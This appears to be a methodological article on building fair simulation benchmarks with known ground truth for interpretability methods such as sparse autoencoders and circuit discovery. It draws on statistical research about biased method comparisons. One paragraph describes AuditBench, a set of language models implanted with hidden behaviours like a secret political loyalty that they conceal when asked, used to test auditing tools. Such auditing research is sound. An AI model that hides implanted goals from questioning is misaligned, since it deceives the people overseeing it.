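# Designing fair simulation benchmarks for interpretability methods with known ground truth

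## Why interpretability methods are tested on planted answers, and what a simulation study is

A planted benchmark tests interpretability methods, which researchers use to try to explain how a neural network works inside. The researcher hides a known structure in artificial data or in a specially made network, runs a method on it, and scores how much of the structure the method finds. The hidden structure is the ground truth, the correct answer that the researcher knows because they put it there. Statisticians have tested their own methods this way for decades. They call such a test a simulation study and have published guidance on planning, running and reporting one.

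### Features, superposition and circuits

A neural network passes its input, say a sentence, through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A list of 768 numbers is a point, or vector, in a space of 768 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as "written in French" or "mentions a dog". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature as a direction in this space. They cite a well-known result about word vectors, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as though gender had a direction. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

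The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store features as directions. Researchers dispute how far it holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, which is evidence against the strong form. The weak form is hard to refute, and the result of a test can depend on how the researcher defines the feature. In a network trained on the board game Othello, a linear classifier was only 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling "my disc" from "your disc". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only when it specifies the model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature.

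Artificial data for testing feature-finding methods usually assume the hypothesis. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate such data on a large scale in *SynthSAEBench*. They call their benchmark a lower-bound test because a method that fails when the hypothesis holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model. Success on the benchmark is weaker evidence of how a method will perform on a real model than failure is.

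A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model may well represent more properties than that. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a tiny case in which two features share a single number. When present, the first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. A reading of 1 then means that only the first feature is present, and −1 means that only the second is. A reading of 0 is ambiguous, because it occurs both when neither feature is present and when both are present and cancel. This ambiguity causes few errors when features are rare. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present on only 0.25% of inputs, and the code misleads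 only on those.

Elhage and colleagues saw small networks do this in training. When features were dense, meaning active much of the time, a network with five features and two dimensions kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, the network kept all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon. They add that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

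To undo this packing, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic design, which in slightly simplified notation is

f = ReLU(E a + b), â = D f + c.

The encoder E turns an activation vector a into a list f with one entry for each learned unit, or latent, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. The decoder D multiplies each active latent by its learned direction and sums the results to give â, a reconstruction of a. The vectors b and c are offsets. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimize the loss ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second term sums the latents' activity, which pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient λ sets the tradeoff between accurate reconstruction and sparsity. Researchers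 report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on one input.

For example, an SAE for the two features that share one number could have two latents, with directions +1 and −1 and no offsets. When the activation is −1, the first latent is 0, the second is 1, and the decoder correctly returns −1. On the rare input with both features present, the activation is 0, so both latents are 0 and the decoder returns 0, which is a perfect reconstruction even though the SAE has missed both features.

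The other main thing these methods look for is a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given computation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for one in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John", and it gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The researchers replaced the outputs of individual heads with their outputs on sentences with other names, and observed how the prediction changed. This led them to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to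 the output.

### Why a real network has no answer key

Nobody can look up whether those 26 heads are the right ones. Wang and colleagues set three criteria for their circuit: it should perform the task as well as the whole model, contain every component the model uses for the task, and contain nothing irrelevant. The circuit did clearly better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest of these tests. Some heads also start copying the name only after the usual heads have been knocked out, so an investigator's findings depend on which heads they remove. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that validating any procedure for checking circuits requires testing whether it can tell true circuits from false ones, and nobody knows the true circuits in the models people care about.

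Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are in the same position. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application to language models, stressed that the method needs only unlabelled activations. This is convenient for training, but it means there are no correct answers to check the learned features against. Karvonen and colleagues note that researchers rely instead on proxies, mainly how well an SAE reconstructs activations at a given sparsity. They add that an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, could in theory reconstruct every activation without explaining anything.

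*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a proxy can mislead. The researchers planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, a few of them common and most of them rare, and trained four SAE designs. The four designs reproduced about 71% of the variance of the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. On a real model, the researchers could have measured the variance reproduced but not the share of features recovered.

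Researchers make answer keys in three ways, one of which is to generate synthetic activations without a network, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do by summing planted directions. The answer key is then complete, because the researcher knows every direction and which features are active on every sample.

Researchers can also build or train a network to hold a known circuit, which then serves as the answer key. A tool called Tracr compiles a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Most weights in a Tracr network are zero, and none of its features are in superposition. To get more natural-looking networks, Gupta and colleagues trained 86 transformers to follow circuits specified in advance.

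Researchers can also implant a behaviour in an ordinary language model by altering its training data. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that the model does not disclose when asked. These are the most realistic of the three kinds of test object, but researchers know the least about the right answer: they know what the model does but not which components do it. Investigators found models trained on synthetic documents easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) treats as an open question whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours also helps with those that arise naturally.

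### A simulation study in miniature

A statistician with one real dataset faces the same obstacle. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from data by a procedure whose ranges should contain the true value in 95% of datasets. With only one dataset and an unknown true value, the statistician cannot check whether the procedure achieves that rate.

Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, use artificial data to check a method for computing a confidence interval for a mean. They draw 30 numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, compute the interval as if the mean were unknown, and note whether it contains 0. They do this 30,000 times, with fresh numbers in each repetition. The interval contained the true mean in 95.0% of repetitions, a share that statisticians call the coverage. Another 30,000 repetitions would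 give a slightly different coverage, and the Monte Carlo standard error measures this uncertainty. Here it is √(95 × 5 / 30,000), or about 0.1 percentage points. A standard error of 0.5 percentage points would require only 1,900 repetitions.

Even a study this small leaves room to choose which results to report. Coverage was 91.5% among the third of repetitions with the narrowest intervals and 98.0% among the third with the widest. This difference doesn't concern Morris and colleagues, because an analyst with one dataset cannot tell which third it belongs to. But a critic of the method could have published only the 91.5% figure without saying anything false.

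Simulation studies are routine in medical statistics. Morris and colleagues found that 199 of the 264 research articles in the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine* included at least one simulation study.

### The five parts of a plan

Morris and colleagues propose planning such a study in five parts: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures (ADEMP). *Tidy simulation* (2025) adopts this scheme and adds that readers also need a table of the factors that vary across conditions.

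The table below shows the scheme alongside two studies. The first is the worked example in Morris and colleagues' tutorial, which compares three statistical models that estimate how much a treatment changes the death rate in a clinical trial. The second is SynthSAEBench, together with a later study on the same artificial data, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). The later study adds an oracle, an artificial method that is given the true answer, so its score is the best attainable. It also adds three SAEs with random or shuffled weights as negative controls, which a sound measure must score low.

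| Part | What the researcher decides | In the clinical-trial example | In a benchmark for sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | What the study should find out | Whether a wrong assumption about how the death rate changes over time distorts the estimated treatment effect | Which SAE designs recover known features, and how the others fail |
| Data-generating mechanism (generator) | The full recipe, with all its settings, that produces the artificial data or network | 500 patients, assigned to treatment at random; a death rate that is constant in one version and rises in the other | 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, with set frequencies, correlations and a hierarchy; about 34 features active per sample |
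| Estimand | The exact quantity or object that a method is supposed to recover | The treatment effect, set at −0.5 (the logarithm of the ratio of the two death rates) | The planted directions, and which features are active on each sample |
| Methods | The procedures on trial | The exponential, Weibull and Cox models | Five SAE designs at L0 from 15 to 45; in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also the oracle and the negative controls |
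| Performance measures | The numbers that say how close a method's output came to the estimand | Bias (the average error), coverage, standard errors | Average similarity between each learned direction and its planted partner; accuracy of each latent as a detector of its feature |

The same rows apply to circuits and doctored models, with different entries. In InterpBench, the generator is the program and the training procedure, and the estimand is the set of components that implement the program. In AuditBench, the estimand is the hidden behaviour, and the measure is how often an investigating agent uncovers it with a given tool.

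The results of the clinical-trial example depend heavily on how the data are generated. With a constant death rate, all three models came within 0.003 of the true effect on average, less than the Monte Carlo standard error of 0.005. With a rising death rate, the exponential model, which assumes a constant one, was off by 0.049 on average, about a tenth of the effect, while the Weibull and Cox models were off by 0.005 and 0.006. The first version alone would have given the researchers no reason to prefer the Weibull or Cox model to the simpler exponential model. The Weibull model fits both versions exactly because both sets of data come from a Weibull model. That does no harm in a teaching example, but if a paper introduced the Weibull model as a new method, readers would want to know why the data took that form.

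Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observe that nearly all work on new SAE designs already includes experiments on synthetic data, and that many papers construct their own set-up. The people who propose the method then also choose the generator, the estimand, the competitors and the measure. Those choices can favour their method even if nobody intends to cheat. For example, someone who designs an SAE for hierarchical features will naturally plant hierarchical features. Morris and colleagues raise this problem for statisticians, asking "Does the data-generating mechanism favour certain methods over others?" and how anyone could check and justify the answer. The statistical ideal is a neutral comparison, run by people who have no stake in which method wins and who choose its parts on stated grounds. In interpretability, the builders of a benchmark often do have a stake, so a benchmark with planted answers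 needs a way to avoid favouring their method.

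## How a simulation study comes to favour its authors' method

Statisticians and bioinformaticians have measured how much the result of a comparison depends on who runs it. They studied methods for tasks such as classifying patients or cleaning genetic data, and some of their evidence comes from real data rather than simulations. But running those comparisons involved the same kinds of decisions as building a planted benchmark.

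### New methods win in the papers that introduce them

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) surveyed comparisons of classification methods. The survey screened the titles of 5,100 articles published in seven journals between 2010 and 2012 and selected 59 on the subject, of which 55 compared at least two methods on real data. Of these 55 articles, 43 introduced a new method, and none of the 43 concluded that the new method was worse than existing ones. Some claimed that it was generally superior, others that it was similarly accurate with another advantage such as speed, and others only that it was similarly accurate. The remaining 12 articles compared only existing methods, and 5 of them named no clear winner.

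The articles that introduced new methods used about as many data sets, competitors and accuracy measures as the pure comparisons, so they were not visibly less thorough. But the survey cannot show whether their comparisons were biased or whether researchers do not publish methods that fail. Boulesteix and colleagues describe how publication alone could mislead readers. In their example, ten teams have the same promising idea, which does not actually help. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth gets a good result by luck, and the tenth adjusts the method until the results look good, so readers see only two papers, both favourable.

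Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, measured how much of this success lasts. They examined 27 studies of methods that clean up raw data from a chip measuring methylation, a chemical marking of DNA. When a paper introduced a method and compared it with an older one, they looked for later papers that compared the same two methods and were written by people who had developed neither. The newer method ranked higher in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the introducing papers, but in 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) in the later papers, with a tie counting as half. When they counted each analysis within a paper separately, the figures were 83.2% and 61.2%. By either count, the newer methods' margin above 50% shrank by about two thirds.

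These figures are rough. Buchka and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers had introduced the methods. The comparisons overlapped too much to allow confidence intervals, and a narrow win counted the same as a wide one.

A recent audit in another field, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It covered variants of SMOTE, a 2002 technique that creates artificial examples of a rare category by interpolating between real ones. In the papers that proposed them, the variants beat SMOTE in 79.0% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found that the gains shrank when the analyst used a strong learning algorithm and tuned the threshold for assigning a case to the rare category.

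### What makes a comparison neutral

Boulesteix and colleagues call a comparison neutral if it meets three conditions:

- The article's main focus is the comparison itself, not a new method.
- The authors are reasonably neutral. Someone who published one of the methods six months ago is less likely to be neutral than someone who has used several of them as a statistical consultant.
- The authors choose the evaluation criteria, methods and data sets in a rational way. For example, they might include every method that at least three applied studies have used, and draw data sets that represent the field.

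A study can meet one condition and fail another. Some of the later papers that Buchka and colleagues counted as neutral introduced a third method of their own. These papers met the second condition for the two older methods, because their authors had no obvious reason to prefer either, but comparing those two was not their main focus. Boulesteix and colleagues warn that authors in this position pay less attention to the competing methods and may underestimate them. A team with no stake in any method can also meet the second condition but fail the third by picking unrepresentative data.

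### A made-up method that beats its rivals

In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023) invented a method with no expected advantage and made it look better than its established competitors. The method, the adaptive importance elastic net (AINET), predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will develop a disease. It modifies the elastic net, an established form of regression that penalizes large coefficients and so shrinks the influence of unhelpful predictors. AINET first fits a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and calculates each predictor's share of the total importance in the forest. It then multiplies the penalty on each predictor by one minus that share, so more important predictors receive a lighter penalty.

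Because the shares add up to 1, the multipliers average 0.98 with 50 predictors, and the penalty barely differs from the ordinary one.

Pawel and colleagues wrote and registered a protocol before they ran the main study. Their generator drew the predictors from a normal distribution and the outcome from a logistic regression model, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. They varied four settings:

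- the number of patients, from 100 to 5,000;
- the correlation between predictors, from 0 to 0.95;
- the share of patients with the outcome, from 1% to 10%;
- the number of events per variable, from 0.5 to 20.

Events per variable is the number of patients with the outcome divided by the number of predictors. If 5% of 1,000 patients have the disease, there are 50 events, so 0.5 events per variable means 100 predictors. Prediction is hard here because there are few events to learn from. After dropping unreasonable combinations, the researchers had 128 scenarios.

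Their main performance measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower scores are better. They wanted a Monte Carlo standard error of 0.0001, and a pilot run gave a worst-case variance of 0.2 for the squared difference on one patient. With 10,000 test patients in each repetition, they needed 0.2 / (10,000 × 0.0001²) = 2,000 repetitions per scenario.

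In the registered study, AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net, as expected. Plain logistic regression beat AINET in most scenarios, which is unsurprising since the data came from a logistic model. AINET did better than the random forest in most scenarios and better than another variant, the adaptive elastic net, in almost all of them.

The researchers then made three changes.

1. They altered the generator. They added scenarios in which only a few predictors mattered and one effect was non-linear. AINET now beat logistic regression when there were also few events per variable.
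2. They removed a competitor. AINET was still hardly better than the elastic net, if at all, so they dropped the elastic net. They note that an author could defend the remaining line-up as one less flexible method, one more flexible method and one of similar flexibility.
3. They reported selectively. AINET still failed to win in some scenarios, so they showed only those with few events per variable. An author could cite the journal's page limit, or present AINET as a method designed for data with many predictors.

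The second change, removing the elastic net from the comparison, was the most misleading. AINET and the elastic net performed about equally even on the altered data, so the elastic net shared most of AINET's advantage over logistic regression. Without that comparison, a reader would credit the whole advantage to the new idea. A careful reviewer might ask the authors to put the elastic net back, but without the protocol, no reviewer could discover that the authors had started with a different generator.

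Pawel and colleagues list 20 questionable practices across the design, execution and reporting stages. Most of the design practices involve leaving a decision open, which makes it easier to decide later by looking at the results. The table pairs the practices from the first two stages.

| Decision | At the design stage | During execution |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Leaving it vague or undefined | Changing it to get the desired result |
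| Generator | Leaving it vague or undefined | Adapting it to get the desired result |
| Methods and their settings | Not specifying which methods to compare, or with what settings | Adding or removing competitors; tuning some methods selectively |
| Estimands and performance measures | Leaving them vague or undefined | Choosing the measure that gives the desired result |
| Missing results, for example when a method fails to converge | Setting no clear rule for handling them | Changing the rules for excluding or filling in results |
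| Number of repetitions | Giving no justification for it | Choosing the number, or the seed of the random number generator, to get the desired result |

When reporting the study, authors may justify a decision after the fact as though they had planned it, report only the favourable results, or leave out the Monte Carlo uncertainty. They may also fail to share the code and computing details needed to rerun the study, or describe the design too briefly for anyone to repeat it.

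Many of the practices in the right-hand column are also ordinary ways to learn how a method behaves. Trying a new generator does no harm if the authors also report the results from the old one. Pawel and colleagues consider some practices more serious in themselves, particularly searching for a random seed that makes the favoured method win. They stress that researchers rarely act with malicious intent. People tend to read ambiguous evidence in their own favour and are good at finding reasons for a choice that suits them.

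### The choice of data

AINET shows what authors could do. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) studied how changing the study design affects the performance of real methods. They reproduced the results of two papers that each introduced a method for the same task, then tested each method on the other paper's design, meaning its data, competitors and performance measures.

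They did this for two tasks. PINSPlus and NEMO sort cancer patients into subtypes using several kinds of molecular data, and their authors tested them mainly on real data. SFMEB and MBCdeg look for genes whose activity differs between two groups, and their authors tested them mainly on simulated data.

| Method | On its authors' design | On the rival's design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Found subtypes with significantly different survival in 25 of 34 data sets, the most of any method | Among the three worst methods on the same kind of count |
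| NEMO | Found such subtypes in more of the 10 data sets than any competitor | Still the best, with 16 of 34 data sets |
| SFMEB | Best in 13 of 15 simulated settings | Worse than every competitor in 17 of 24 settings, but clearly the best in 5 |
| MBCdeg | Generally good, but failed in some settings where more than half of the genes differed | Worse than every competitor in 10 of 15 settings |

Three of the four methods did worse on the rival's design. Nießl and colleagues then swapped the data, competitors and measures one at a time and found that the data made the largest difference. PINSPlus ranked first on every survival measure on its own authors' data, whichever methods it was compared with, but was among the worst on NEMO's data. Yet all ten cancer types in NEMO's design were also in PINSPlus's, the data came from the same public source, and PINSPlus had succeeded on nine of those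 ten in its own paper. The two sets of data differed mainly in how the teams had prepared them. NEMO's authors, for example, kept only the 5,000 most variable methylation measurements, while PINSPlus's authors kept more than 20,000 for every cancer type.

In the simulated example, the generator suited SFMEB's special strength, which is that it does not need to put the samples on a common scale. Most methods for finding such genes must do this first, and a mistake at this step can spoil the results. The SFMEB paper included several settings where the step is likely to go wrong, such as data mixed from two sources with different effect sizes. The generator in the MBCdeg paper had no such settings, so SFMEB's strength gave it no advantage there.

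Cluster analysis looks for groups in unlabelled data, so it too lacks a reliable ground truth for real data. In *Benchmarking in cluster analysis*, Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues (2018) advise against generating data in a way that one-sidedly favours some methods by matching their explicit or implicit assumptions about how the data arise.

Researchers can also end up adapting the method to the data, which Boulesteix and colleagues consider perhaps the subtlest source of over-optimism. Researchers improve a method by trial and error, and each time they keep a change because it helped on their test data, the method becomes a little more adapted to those data. In a simulation study, drawing fresh data from the same generator does not solve this problem, because the method has adapted to the generator and not just to particular draws.

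Four methods, each tested on one new design, are far too few to estimate how often this happens. Nießl and colleagues do not assume that any of the four teams optimized its design, and they consider it especially unlikely for NEMO, whose team reused the design of its own earlier benchmark. NEMO was also the method whose results held up on the new design. This single case is consistent with the idea that fixing the design in advance reduces the bias.

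### Tuning, scoring and reporting

Authors usually work harder on their own method than on its competitors. Buchka and colleagues point out that authors will look for a bug if their own method gives a noticeably bad result, but may accept the same result from a competitor. Authors may also try many settings for their own method and leave the others at their defaults.

A method tried with more settings than its competitor wins more often, even if the two methods are equally good. Suppose that every setting of both methods has the same true quality and the scores differ only by independent random noise. If the authors try nine settings of their own method and one of the competitor's, each of the ten is equally likely to get the top score, so the authors' method wins 90% of the time. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar experiment on two systems of identical true quality.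 When the same test items were used both to choose the best variant and to report its score, the system with more variants won 71–88% of the time, depending on the numbers of variants. Reporting the score on separate items removed nearly all the bias.

A poor choice of competitors has a similar effect to poor tuning. Intharah and colleagues found that papers proposing SMOTE variants mostly compared them with plain SMOTE. Simpler remedies exist, such as giving the rare category more weight in training, and neither the papers in the audit nor the independent studies show that the variants beat these remedies with a strong learning algorithm. A high win rate against SMOTE is therefore weak evidence that anyone needs the variants.

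The choice of performance measure and how to summarize it can also favour the authors' method. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a published benchmark of 13 methods for predicting patients' survival on 18 real data sets. They varied which data sets to count (9 options), which performance measure to use (2), how to fill in results when a method failed (4) and how to combine results across data sets (4). This gave 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings of the same methods.

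Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and four others came second in at least one. The remaining method ignores everything known about the individual patient, yet it still came third in at least one ranking. Ten methods came last or tied for last at least once. The performance measure and the data sets influenced the rankings most. A researcher could defend using either of the two measures. One assesses only whether a method puts patients in the right order of risk, while the other also assesses whether the predicted probabilities are accurate.

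Choosing options one at a time can favour a method as much as searching through all 288 combinations, which an honest researcher would not do. When Nießl and colleagues picked the best option for a given method one decision at a time, eight of the 13 methods reached their highest rank in any combination. For 11 of the 13, the process took no more than two changes.

This flexibility misleads readers only if authors report just the ranking that most favours their method, because readers then cannot see that the winner depends on the analysis and may take the result as evidence of superiority. Selective reporting is hard to prove from published papers, but some patterns are consistent with it. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), a meta-analysis of methods that choose which input variables to keep, found that new methods won between 33.3% and 100% of their comparisons. The win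 rate was generally higher in papers with fewer data sets and competitors. Deliberate selection could produce this pattern, but so could chance, since small studies give more extreme results and authors are more likely to publish the favourable ones. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) reports related signs in research on solving the equations of fluid flow, where some methods that succeeded on one equation did worse on others or with different parameters.

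### Innocent explanations

Some of the new methods' success is deserved, because researchers learn from earlier methods and try to correct their faults. A new method should therefore win more often than not. Buchka and colleagues interpret the 64.3% they found in later papers as a sign of both real progress and earlier exaggeration. Mistakes also do not always favour the authors' method. A coding error in the SFMEB paper inflated some of the competitors' scores, and SFMEB's lead on its own design grew when Nießl and colleagues corrected the error.

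A method may also do worse in a later study because that study does not test what the method is for. NEMO can handle patients who lack one type of molecular data, and in its own paper it beat its competitors by a wider margin on such data. PINSPlus cannot handle these patients, so its authors included none in their design, which therefore did not test this ability. Authors can legitimately plant the kind of structure their new method was built to find, because readers need to know whether the method can find it at all. Van Mechelen and colleagues ask only that authors say honestly how they chose the data, and suggest including cases where the method does not work.

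In *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) classify the first evaluation of a new method as exploratory research, which looks for what might work. Confirmatory research tests a precise hypothesis that the researchers fixed in advance. After surveying 115 biostatistics articles, they concluded that most published studies of methods are essentially exploratory, even if some look confirmatory.

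Finally, authors know best how to use their own method. Nießl and colleagues chose settings for four methods they had not invented, before seeing the results, and they acknowledge that the inventors might have chosen better. PINSPlus's inventors, for example, might have rescaled NEMO's data before applying their method. Some of the fall in performance may therefore come from inexpert use, in which case the later study understates performance, just as the original may have overstated it. Involving the inventors of every method would avoid this problem. But most people who use a method did not invent it, and Nießl and colleagues suggest that how well it performs for non-experts may matter more.

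## What toy-model validation in interpretability papers has shown

Researchers often first test a new interpretability method on a toy model, a small artificial data set or network. To judge such a test, a reader needs to know who built the toy model, which assumption it shares with the method, which competing methods the paper tested, and what other researchers found later.

### From explaining superposition to testing SAEs

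Elhage and colleagues built their toy model in 2022 to study superposition, not to test an interpretability method. The model takes a list x of feature strengths, compresses it into a shorter list and tries to restore the original:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀW x + b).

The matrix W turns, say, five feature strengths into two numbers, and its transpose Wᵀ turns those two numbers back into five. Each column of W is the direction the network learned for one feature. Researchers can read these directions off the trained matrix and use them to check the results of methods that look for feature directions.

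Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that some synthetic tests of SAEs use fewer than ten features that occur independently of one another. *A is for Absorption* (2024) shows why independence matters. It trains an SAE with four latents on a toy model with four features, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, just as the word "short" always comes with the property "starts with S". This change caused a fault called absorption, in which the latent for feature 0 no longer fired when feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 also took on feature 0's direction.

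The sparsity penalty causes the SAE to merge the two features. Suppose that both features have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles. A correct SAE represents them with two latents, each with an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2. A single latent that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the input equally well with an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. Because feature 1 never occurs alone, merging the features does not make reconstruction worse. This SAE would have received a perfect score on a test with only independent features.

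### Matryoshka SAEs

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) proposed an SAE design that counteracts absorption. A Matryoshka SAE keeps its latents in a fixed order. During training, the first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must a longer run that includes them, and so on up to the full set. The loss is the sum of these reconstruction errors. If an early "punctuation mark" latent stopped firing on commas because a later "comma" latent had absorbed it, the early latents alone would reconstruct commas badly and the loss would rise.

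Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on a tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, in which a child feature can occur only with its parent. They adapted this generator from *A is for Absorption*, where it was designed to produce feature absorption, the fault that the Matryoshka SAE corrects. They compared their method only with a standard SAE, which absorbed the parent features, while the Matryoshka SAE learned directions close to the true ones. They showed this with heatmaps and plots of activations, not with a score.

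The toy test also used information that nobody has about a real network. Both SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were true features, and an automatic control steered the Matryoshka SAE towards the true average number of active features, 1.2338. The paper's appendix lists this control only among the Matryoshka settings. This difference probably does not explain the result, because a later study gave the standard SAE the same kind of control on a similar tree and it still absorbed parent features.

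In their main comparison, Bussmann and colleagues tested the Matryoshka SAE against six other SAE designs on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. One was BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of inputs. With 40 latents active on average, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK. It reproduced slightly less of the variance of the activations, 70% against 72%. This is much better evidence of an advantage than the toy test, but the comparison was not neutral, because the measures came from SAEBench, and two of the Matryoshka paper's four authors, Karvonen and Nanda, also co-wrote SAEBench.

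### Matching Pursuit SAEs

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, extended the code of the Matryoshka toy model to test a design of their own. An ordinary SAE computes all its latents at once, but a Matching Pursuit SAE picks them one at a time. It finds the latent whose direction d fits the activation best, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder, or residual:

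new residual = r − (d · r) d.

Costa and colleagues designed this SAE for hierarchies in which parents' directions are at right angles to their children's, while siblings' directions may overlap. They cite earlier work that found roughly this arrangement in real networks. Their generator uses the same arrangement, with 20 features in 20 dimensions. Eleven features are top-level, and three of those have three children each. Siblings never occur together, so each sample contains one or two features. They varied the cosine similarity between siblings' directions from 0 to 0.9.

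These data suit the method well. Features that overlap never occur in the same sample, so an SAE that has the right directions makes no mistakes on them. For example, suppose that a sample contains a parent with strength 1.6 and its child with strength 1.4. Because the two directions are at right angles, the first step measures exactly 1.6 along the parent and removes it. The second step measures 1.4 along the child, and nothing remains after it is removed. An absent sibling whose overlap with the child is 0.3 registers only 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42, so the method does not pick it.

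The SAE still has to learn the directions. It learned them perfectly at overlaps of 0 and 0.3 and partly at 0.6, but all the designs did badly at 0.9. Among the competitors, the standard SAE and BatchTopK absorbed parent features throughout. The Matryoshka SAE sometimes avoided absorption but distorted the relations between siblings, and two of the four runs shown for zero overlap failed.

The same design had worked on a very similar tree when its inventors, Bussmann and colleagues, tested it. The two tests differed in several ways, including the strengths of the features, which were fixed in the first test and varied in the second. Costa and colleagues also trained for only 15,000 steps, compared with 40,000 in the earlier test, at the same batch size. The published results do not show whether longer training would have fixed the failed runs.

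Costa and colleagues write that they did not mean to propose a "superior" design, and that the method may work poorly on flat or entangled features. In their tests on four vision models, it explained more of the variance than the other SAEs at comparable sparsity. They took this as indirect evidence that it may capture features that ordinary SAEs miss.

### Matching Pursuit on a benchmark by other researchers

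Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later ran five SAE designs, including Matching Pursuit, on SynthSAEBench, with five random seeds for each L0 value. The Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but scored poorly at matching the planted directions and at detecting the features. The Matryoshka SAEs, which had done badly in Costa and colleagues' test, recovered the features best.

To find out why, the researchers kept the number of features fixed and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, with L0 at 25. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions. In the standard version, with 768 dimensions, the overlap between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, so it would be about 0.26 at 256 dimensions and 0.11 at 1,536.

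As the overlap between features increased, Matching Pursuit explained more variance but recovered the true features less well. The other four designs explained less variance, because overlap makes features harder to tell apart. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits the overlap to improve its reconstruction without learning the features themselves.

The earlier example suggests how this could happen. If the parent and child overlap by 0.3, the first step measures 1.6 + 0.3 × 1.4 = 2.02 along the parent, more than the true 1.6. After the second step, a residual of length 0.4 remains even though the SAE has picked both correct latents. An SAE with thousands of latents is likely to have an unrelated one that fits part of this residual, and using it reduces the error.

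Costa and colleagues' toy model could not have revealed the problem, because overlapping features never occurred together in it. Their results on vision models could not have revealed it either, because the true features of those models are unknown. Chanin had already seen a similar pattern on a real language model. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025), he trained Matching Pursuit SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs reconstructed activations very well, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that they scored poorly on SAEBench.

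This later test also has limits. Costa and colleagues' SAE stops when the residual is small or when it has no new latents to add, while the version on SynthSAEBench always takes a fixed number of steps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain that early stopping complicates training and has not been shown to help. They also improved the Matryoshka SAE's results with a new training term, so the two designs did not receive equal attention. SynthSAEBench gives parents and children random directions, which are only nearly at right angles, so its results do not contradict Costa and colleagues' finding that the method works when its assumption holds exactly. But like Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, they show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the true features.

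### Parameter decomposition

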